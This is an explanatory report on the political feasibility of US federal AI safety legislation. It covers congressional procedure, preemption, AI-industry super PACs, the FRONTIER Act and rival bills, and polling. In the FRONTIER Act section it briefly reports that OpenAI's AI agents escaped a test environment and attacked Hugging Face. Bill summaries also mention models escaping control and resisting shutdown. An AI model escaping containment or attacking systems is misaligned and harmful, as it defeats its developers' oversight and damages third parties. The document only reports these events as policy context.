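# The political feasibility of AI safety policy and whether its advocates should work in elections

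## How AI safety bills and election campaigns work in the United States

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety legislation is binding law meant to reduce severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as their use in making biological weapons or attacking a power grid. Congress and the state legislatures can both pass such laws, and several states have. In Congress, AI bills had stalled by the summer of 2026 even though members of both parties wanted to do something, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, under a Republican president.

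People who want to pass or block a law can lobby officials or try to replace them. Either way, rules on votes and money determine much of what they can achieve before anyone argues about AI.

### What counts as a significant law

A safety law is significant if it changes what frontier developers must do and penalizes those that don't comply. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Bills usually identify them by how much computation they use to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations.

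The mildest significant AI safety laws require transparency. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Audit requirements go further because someone outside the company checks its work. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A bill can also ban conduct outright. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

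Political feasibility here means the probability that a given measure becomes law within a given time, in a form that still does what it was meant to do. New York's bill contained both a transparency duty and a ban, but only the transparency duty became law in such a form.

### From committee to the president's desk

A federal bill starts with a member of the House or the Senate and goes to a committee with authority over its subject. Most bills never get past the committee, usually because its chair doesn't bring them up for a vote. The majority party picks the chair, so party control of a chamber affects an AI bill's chances long before the floor vote.

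In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which of the surviving bills reach the floor. A bill passes with a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. If 218 members sign a discharge petition, they can force a vote that the leaders oppose, but these petitions seldom succeed.

The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, except that senators must first agree to end debate, and that takes 60 of the 100. Forty-one senators who refuse can block a bill indefinitely. This is the filibuster. NPR's reporters concluded in July that AI regulation would almost certainly need a bipartisan compromise even if Republicans kept Congress, and the arithmetic is no kinder to a Democratic majority short of 60. (A majority of senators could abolish the filibuster for legislation, as earlier majorities did for nominations.)

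Supporters of a bill have two partial ways around the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. The first is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain bills by simple majority. Each provision has to be chiefly about spending or revenue, though, and a duty to audit AI models is hard to present as either. The second is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the defence authorisation act. The whole package still needs 60 votes, but the measure gets a place on the calendar and the votes of members who would not reject a defence bill over one clause.

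Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate at full attendance. A bill the president opposes therefore needs seven more senators than one he will sign, and many more House members. All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

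### Preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can use that power to override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. How far preemption reaches depends on the wording of the federal law.

Suppose one state requires developers to report incidents and have yearly audits, while a second state requires only a published safety plan. Congress then passes a law that requires incident reports. Under full preemption, the federal law overrides both state laws, including the audit requirement. Under floor preemption, it overrides weaker state rules, so developers in the second state must now report incidents, but the first state keeps its audits. Congress could also override state laws without replacing them, which is usually called a moratorium.

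Supporters of full preemption argue that fifty sets of rules raise costs and slow the industry. One advertisement against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to NPR. Opponents answer that states have passed laws while Congress has mostly only drafted them, so preemption without a strong federal standard would remove the only protection in force. The filibuster lets a minority of senators block either a federal safety law or a federal law that overrides state safety laws.

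### Primaries, general elections and safe seats

Every two years, all House seats and about a third of Senate seats are up for election. A party's voters first choose its candidate in a primary, and the nominees meet in the general election in November. The rules differ by state. Some states hold a runoff between the two leading candidates if nobody wins a majority. California and Washington put all candidates on one primary ballot and send the top two to November, regardless of party, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* explained.

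Many districts lean so far towards one party that its candidate is almost certain to win in November. In those districts, the primary decides who holds the seat, and far fewer people vote in it. In a hypothetical district, 300,000 people vote in November and 70 per cent of them reliably back one party. If 80,000 people vote in that party's primary and split between five candidates, 28,000 votes may be enough to win, which is less than a tenth of the November turnout. Primary voters also cannot use party labels to choose, since the candidates all belong to the same party, so advertising that makes a name familiar can have more effect.

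New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is a Democratic stronghold, so with Jerry Nadler retiring, the primary of 23 June 2026 was the contest that mattered. Bores lost it to Micah Lasher, another co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Primaries matter in the same way in safe Republican seats. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* listed districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa that reliably vote Republican but where outside money could decide the primary.

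### How money reaches a campaign

American law treats the same dollar differently according to the organisation that spends it.

| Vehicle | What a donor may give (2025–26) | What it may do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own campaign | $3,500 per election from an individual; nothing from a corporation | Whatever the candidate decides | Names of donors above $200 |
| Super PAC | No limit, corporations and unions included | Advertise for or against candidates, without giving to them or coordinating with them | Names of donors, in periodic reports |
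| 501(c)(4) non-profit | No limit | Lobby, run issue advertisements, do some election work | Spending on federal elections; usually not the donors |
| Charity (501(c)(3)) | No limit, and the gift is tax-deductible | Research, education and limited lobbying; no backing or opposing of candidates | Usually not the donors |

The first row covers direct contributions. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the limits on them. One person can give a candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle because the primary and general election count separately, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the other limits. An established political action committee (PAC), which pools capped donations and passes them on, may give a candidate $5,000 per election. An individual may give a national party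 committee $44,300 a year.

The limit on gifts to parties has mattered more since 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The decision left the caps on gifts to candidates in place, and the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) notes that a gift to a party still counts against the candidate's cap if the donor earmarks it for that candidate. A donor who doesn't earmark can give a party more than six times the $7,000 every year, and the party can spend it in coordination with the campaign.

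Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which let corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants that legal framework overturned, argues that such spending decides who can run and shapes what winners do in office. The Court considers independent spending a form of speech and holds that government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance.

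A 501(c)(4), named after a paragraph of the tax code, is the hardest type of political group for outsiders to scrutinize. It can pay for lobbying and for issue advertisements that do not urge people to vote for or against a candidate. It may also do election work so long as this is not its main purpose. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* examines one such group, Innovation Council Action, which promotes President Trump's AI agenda and had announced a $100 million fund. Nearly three months after the announcement, the reporters searched federal and state records and found no spending. They could not tell whether the money existed, since a 501(c)(4) need not name its donors and reports its totals only in an annual tax return. However, if it buys election advertisements or gives to a PAC in a federal race, that spending must appear in FEC records.

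Donors can also pass money through more than one kind of group. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* traced one example from the 2026 primaries. Lead Left PAC registered in late April and in May received about $3 million from Conservative Americans PAC, which got its own money from a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. A super PAC that registers shortly before an election can file its first list of donors after the vote, and that list may lead only to a non-profit.

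Enforcement is weaker still, because the FEC needs four commissioners to act and had two. Since May 2025 it has been able to publish reports but not to open investigations or impose fines, and its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*. On 6 November, former Republican commissioners were still pressing the Senate to confirm new members (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). Coordination between super PACs and candidates was illegal throughout the 2026 campaign, but the FEC could not punish it.

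### Leading the Future

Two networks have dominated AI money in federal elections. The first, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It is a super PAC that supports candidates of both parties and passes money to affiliates, mainly Think Big and American Mission. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity.

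The group says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, but it does not say that it opposes all regulation. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it supports policymakers who want a "smart national regulatory framework". The newspaper's *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the test for candidates as whether they favour a single national approach. In practice, a single national approach usually means federal law overriding state laws (preemption).

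The PAC's fundraising total depends on whether one counts money announced or money received. Several outlets credited it with $125 million in 2025, but its year-end filings show $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). That includes $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At the time, the PAC said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The two filings add up to about $76 million, close to the figure NPR reported in July. Pledges probably make up much of the difference, and some may never be paid. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million but backed out of giving a planned second $25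 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) attributed the decision to his view that the PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization is a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which has three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Press reports often call the whole network a super PAC.

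The group's best-known donor is Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. When it announced a first $20 million in February, Anthropic (2026) listed the priorities it shares with the group: transparency about frontier models, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, a federal framework, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. By July, Anthropic (2026) was also calling for independent evaluation of dangerous models and for governments to have a way to slow or block their deployment, which would add an audit duty and something close to a conditional ban.

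Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to the company's own statements. Reports give different totals mainly because they date from different months. Anthropic's share of the group's funding is less certain. Scripps News put it at half of the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first gift when the group announced that sum. If so, Anthropic's share was then a quarter, and the second gift would raise it to about 40 per cent of $100 million. The group does not have to disclose its other donors.

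The purpose of the money is also in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the February gift as help for candidates. Anthropic said in July that neither gift may be used to influence any election, a condition its February announcement had not mentioned. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found in filings that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter. That money could have come from the group's other donors. But giving $40 million for education and lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns, so the condition separates Anthropic from the elections less than it appears to. Some people at Anthropic also gave directly and publicly for election work, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First PAC.

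Critics doubt the motives of both networks. Molly White, an independent researcher who follows the industry, told NPR that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic replies that the rules it wants would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both networks say they want a federal framework, so their stated positions overlap more than their advertising suggests. They disagree about how strict the framework should be and whether state laws should stand until Congress passes one.

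## Counting the votes for a federal AI safety law

A federal framework for AI needs enough votes to pass Congress, and only about 2 per cent of the bills that members introduced in recent Congresses became law. That figure understates the chances of a bill with serious sponsors, because members introduce many bills to please a group of voters and don't expect them to advance. It also leaves out measures that pass as part of a larger bill.

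In *The Limits of Party* (2020), a study closer to the present case, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee tracked the priorities that majority-party leaders set out at the start of each Congress from 1985 to 2018. The majorities failed on about half of them. Most of their successes had substantial support from the other party, often because the majority had given up part of what it wanted.

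A bill that Democratic leaders adopt as a priority in 2027 might therefore start from roughly even odds, before anyone considers its content or the president. It isn't clear that they will make AI safety a priority. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, named the energy costs of data centres among his priorities, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

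### The arithmetic from January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them, and at least 259 House seats. Republicans will hold 44 Senate seats and at least 173 House seats. Three House seats were still undecided on 1 December.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
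| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats win all three open seats, the last figure falls to 28. These figures assume that everyone votes and every Democrat votes yes. Ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so if one Democrat is absent, the bill needs a fifth Republican. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences reduce the number of votes needed.

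Party unity is the weaker assumption. On 1 December the House passed an overhaul of energy permitting by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had urged them to use their coming majorities as leverage for a better bill, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). An analysis in the National Law Review found Democrats also divided on AI, including over licensing, liability, taxation and whether AI firms should need a federal charter, as banks do. For each Democratic senator who rejects a bill, its sponsors need one more Republican.

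The permitting bill is a good example of what can clear the Senate. It passed 62 to 33, with votes from fourteen Democrats and the independent Angus King, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026), and President Trump had said he would sign it. The same votes would not have been enough to override a veto, falling two short in the Senate and 35 short in the House.

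A bill on data centres fared worse. It would have told state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats then blocked it. The Senate vote was 57–43, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

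Getting four Republican senators to support an AI safety bill seems achievable. Josh Hawley of Missouri has already introduced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. But the Senate is losing two Republicans known for crossing party lines, Susan Collins, who leaves office at the end of the year, and Bill Cassidy, who lost his primary. The Republicans who survived November's elections are probably mostly in safe seats, where a primary challenger endorsed by Trump is a greater danger than any Democrat.

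Overriding a veto is much harder, because it would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and nearly a fifth of House Republicans. Far fewer than the 31 House Republicans needed have publicly supported AI safety work. In November, the leading bill had 11 cosponsors across both parties. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus had just over two dozen members in total, including two Democratic co-chairs and one Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

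### How the FRONTIER Act came about

The bill with the 11 cosponsors is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). It grew out of a bargain between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to support a bill.

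On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks or pay up to $1 million a day. Safety groups immediately campaigned against the preemption clause.

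The draft also covered research funding, school curricula and workforce programmes, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it up. The parts sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced on 23 July. It went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

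That same week, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason to back the bill. In August another cosponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. When Congress returned from Thanksgiving, it had three weeks left and Trahan was still rewriting the bill.

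### What the bill would require

The bill covers any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets out three tiers. Each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it.

| Tier | Threshold, over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the computation threshold | Publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents |
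| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside organization to assess risk controls on a continuing basis |

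The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

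If such a risk is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules.

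These duties are significant by the standard in the previous section because they combine transparency, outside audits and something close to a conditional ban. But the bill makes its emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an administration did not want to use them, there would be no federal substitute.

### Trahan's rewrite and Obernolte's price

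The July bill narrowed the preemption in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Nat Purser, policy director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, praised the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. She called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the clause still targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

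On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

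She can do that in the House, where Democrats can lose 41 of their own members and still pass a bill. The rewrite probably helps her there, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. It hurts her later, in the Senate. Obernolte's office promoted the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", and he had looked for months for a Democrat who would agree to one. Under a federal minimum, developers would still have to follow California and New York rules as well as federal ones, so Republican senators who want a uniform standard would be voting for new federal duties and getting little in return.

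The same goes for the industry, whose lobbying might otherwise win over Republicans. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption, but it shows which part of the bargain its members value. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, is more hopeful. He told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, some companies might accept audits even if the federal law set only a floor, though none has had to choose yet.

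### Two rival bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. That definition could cover systems that companies already use or will soon have, so the bill might halt much of the industry's current work.

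Of the three bills, this one has the weakest prospects of winning enough votes. It would need the support of Trump, who promotes the technology it would stop, and the votes of Democrats who want the industry to grow under supervision. Zoe Lofgren of California, for example, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". The ban could still help a milder bill by making audits look moderate, or hurt it by leading Republicans to associate all safety legislation with a pause.

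Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push a far narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require covered companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The National Law Review lists it with the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan bills that the 60-vote rule favours. The bill is easy to explain and doesn't require a profession of AI auditors. But a shutdown order would come only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have outsiders examine a company's precautions beforehand.

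A Senate bill may matter more than either. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework with enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. As chair, she could advance her own version, and the House would have to negotiate over it.

### What the president would sign

Judging by his statements, Trump is unlikely to support a safety mandate. After the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

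His administration has also acted on this view. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had the same computation threshold as the FRONTIER Act and would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter is weaker evidence of how the administration would treat a federal law, because the administration objects to state AI laws as such. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court.

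In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump therefore does want some kind of federal AI law, and he wants it to preempt state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House framework, but that this could be hard to reconcile with their voters' concerns. The framework's main requests cover children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a bill that matched it closely might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

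In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but does not rule out future regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Opponents of a law can argue that the accord already deals with the problem. Supporters can answer that the president and the companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, and that a statute would only make the promise enforceable. Trump could use that argument to claim a safety law as his own, but nothing he has said suggests he wants to.

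While Congress is in session, a bill becomes law without the president's signature if he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays. Supporters therefore need him only to decide that a veto isn't worth the trouble, which is easier than winning his support.

### Attaching the measure to a defence bill

A president has more to lose by vetoing a bill that also funds or authorizes something he needs. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Republicans who would not have defied him over a minor bill voted to override.

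A current example is a measure to give local communities longer to pay for a water pipeline in Colorado. Trump vetoed it as a standalone bill. Its supporters then put it into a large water resources bill, which passed the House overwhelmingly and was awaiting Senate action in late November, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026).

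For AI, the current test is the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which was still pending on 29 November. Members of both parties wanted to use it to tighten limits on selling AI chips to China. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described members as still circulating revised language, so the contents of the final bill were not settled.

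Chip limits restrict what China can buy but don't require American developers to test their models or report incidents, so a law imposing them would not count as a significant safety law in the sense used here. Its passage would still show that the route works when both parties' leaders agree. The FRONTIER Act does not yet have that agreement, and even its original Republican author has not endorsed the new version.

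The better chances to pass a safety provision come in 2027 and 2028, when Democratic committee chairs will lead the drafting of the next two defence bills. Democrats would no longer have to bargain to add a provision, because the chairs could include it in the draft and Republicans would have to bargain to remove it. Even so, leaders tend to drop any clause that endangers the whole bill. Opponents of regulation can also use large bills. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

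### Putting numbers on the stages

The simplest way to forecast the bill's chances is to estimate the probability that it survives each stage, given that it survived the one before, and multiply these probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative guesses for a bill like Trahan's rewrite, with its audits and incident reports intact, over the two years from January 2027. The table separates cases where Trump would accept the bill from cases where he would oppose it, because his stance affects how Republican senators vote.

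| | Trump would accept the bill | Trump opposes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| House passes it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Senate passes it, after 60 votes to end debate | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| It then becomes law | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of enactment in this case** | **56%** | **1.6%** |

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall chance of about 12 per cent (0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 1.6%). The last stage in the right-hand column represents overriding a veto or attaching the law to a must-pass bill.

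The result depends mainly on Trump's stance. Without the split, the same guesses would give the bill a 0.8 chance in the House, 0.3 in the Senate and 0.52 after that, which also multiplies to 12 per cent. The Senate would then look like the main obstacle, but its figure is low mainly because Trump opposes the bill in four cases out of five and most Republican senators follow him. Doubling the chance that he accepts the bill, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise the total to 23 per cent, while making House passage certain would raise it only to 16.

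Restoring full preemption would not necessarily help. Suppose it raised the chance that Trump accepts the bill to 0.45, but lost so many Democratic votes that the chance of passage fell to 0.4 in the House and, even with his approval, to 0.5 in the Senate. The bill's overall chance of becoming law would then be about 9 per cent, and the law would also override state protections. A compromise would have to preempt enough state law for Trump to claim a national standard, but leave enough in place for Democrats to vote for it. One option is a short preemption period that lapses unless Congress renews it, as in the June draft.

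### Gridlock or an underrated chance

Most published analysis is pessimistic about the chances of a federal AI safety law. The National Law Review article concludes that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 presidential election, citing the veto, the filibuster, divisions among Democrats and the approaching race. It gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls. AsiaOne also reports that any AI legislation faces steep odds while Trump is in office.

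Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, disagrees. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he told Reuters. He argues that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could put AI rules into must-pass bills. Purser is also more optimistic than she was a year ago, because the public is paying more attention and states have begun to pass laws. She works for an organization that wants the law to require audits, which is a reason to give her optimism somewhat less weight.

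The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since the gridlock analysis also makes an exception for a major AI incident. They mostly disagree about how likely an incident is and how much it would change. If there is a one in four chance of an incident serious enough to raise the probability that Trump accepts the bill to 0.6, the total in the example above rises from 12 to 18 per cent. Someone who thinks such an incident is more likely than not would reach 23 per cent or more.

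The Hugging Face attack is some evidence on the second point. It gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a vivid argument in the week they introduced the bill and led one of them to demand a committee vote within weeks. Four months later the leading proposals still had no agreed core, according to the Associated Press, and members had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. But the attack killed nobody, and Republicans with little wish to regulate AI controlled the committees throughout, so Congress might respond differently to a deadlier incident under Democratic chairs.

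Mills also spoke of "legislation" in general, so a law on chip exports or children's chatbots would prove him right even if it required no audits of frontier models.

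## Reading public opinion on AI regulation

Purser's optimism about a federal law rests partly on the public's growing attention to AI. It is unclear how much that attention would help a bill's sponsors, because polls differ widely on how much AI affects votes. One poll found that 56 per cent of voters gave serious weight to AI data centres when they chose a candidate in November, while another found that about 1 per cent voted because of AI. These figures can both be right because the pollsters asked different questions.

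Support is the share of people who favour a policy when a pollster asks about it. Salience is how much the issue weighs in their choice of candidate. Fewer people still would vote for someone else if the candidates' positions on AI were different.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, 70 per cent of them want mandatory audits of frontier developers, and 3 per cent call AI their top issue. That makes 210,000 supporters of audits but only 9,000 people who put AI first, most of whom would back the same party whatever its candidate said about AI. If a fifth of the 9,000 would switch to a candidate who favours audits, that candidate gains 1,800 votes and the opponent loses 1,800, so the margin moves by 3,600. This could decide a close race but wouldn't change the result in a safe seat. A larger fraction might switch in a primary, where party loyalty doesn't stop them, but fewer people vote.

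### Why the figures run from 1 to 56 per cent

The lowest figures come from questions that allow a single answer. Echelon Insights asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list of 16, then a second choice (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October poll in which NBC News asked about the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican firm Cygnal took a poll to learn what had driven people's votes, which Adam Mills reported on in Newsweek (*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

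Other pollsters had people rate each issue separately. In October, the Associated Press-NORC Center asked registered voters which goals should be among the highest priorities for the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the results of an NBC exit poll that asked voters how much data centres had mattered in their vote for Congress.

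| Poll (2026) | What voters had to answer, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Which of these 16 issues matters most? | AI: 1% (another 3% put it second) |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centres: 3% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove your vote? | AI: 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| AP-NORC, October | Should this be one of Congress's highest priorities? | New laws regulating AI: about 40% |
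| NBC exit poll, November | How much did this matter to your vote? | Data centres: 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

When voters can choose only one issue, AI competes with the cost of living, which 29 per cent of Echelon's respondents put first. When they rate issues separately, they can call all of them important, and many do. In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published on election night, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

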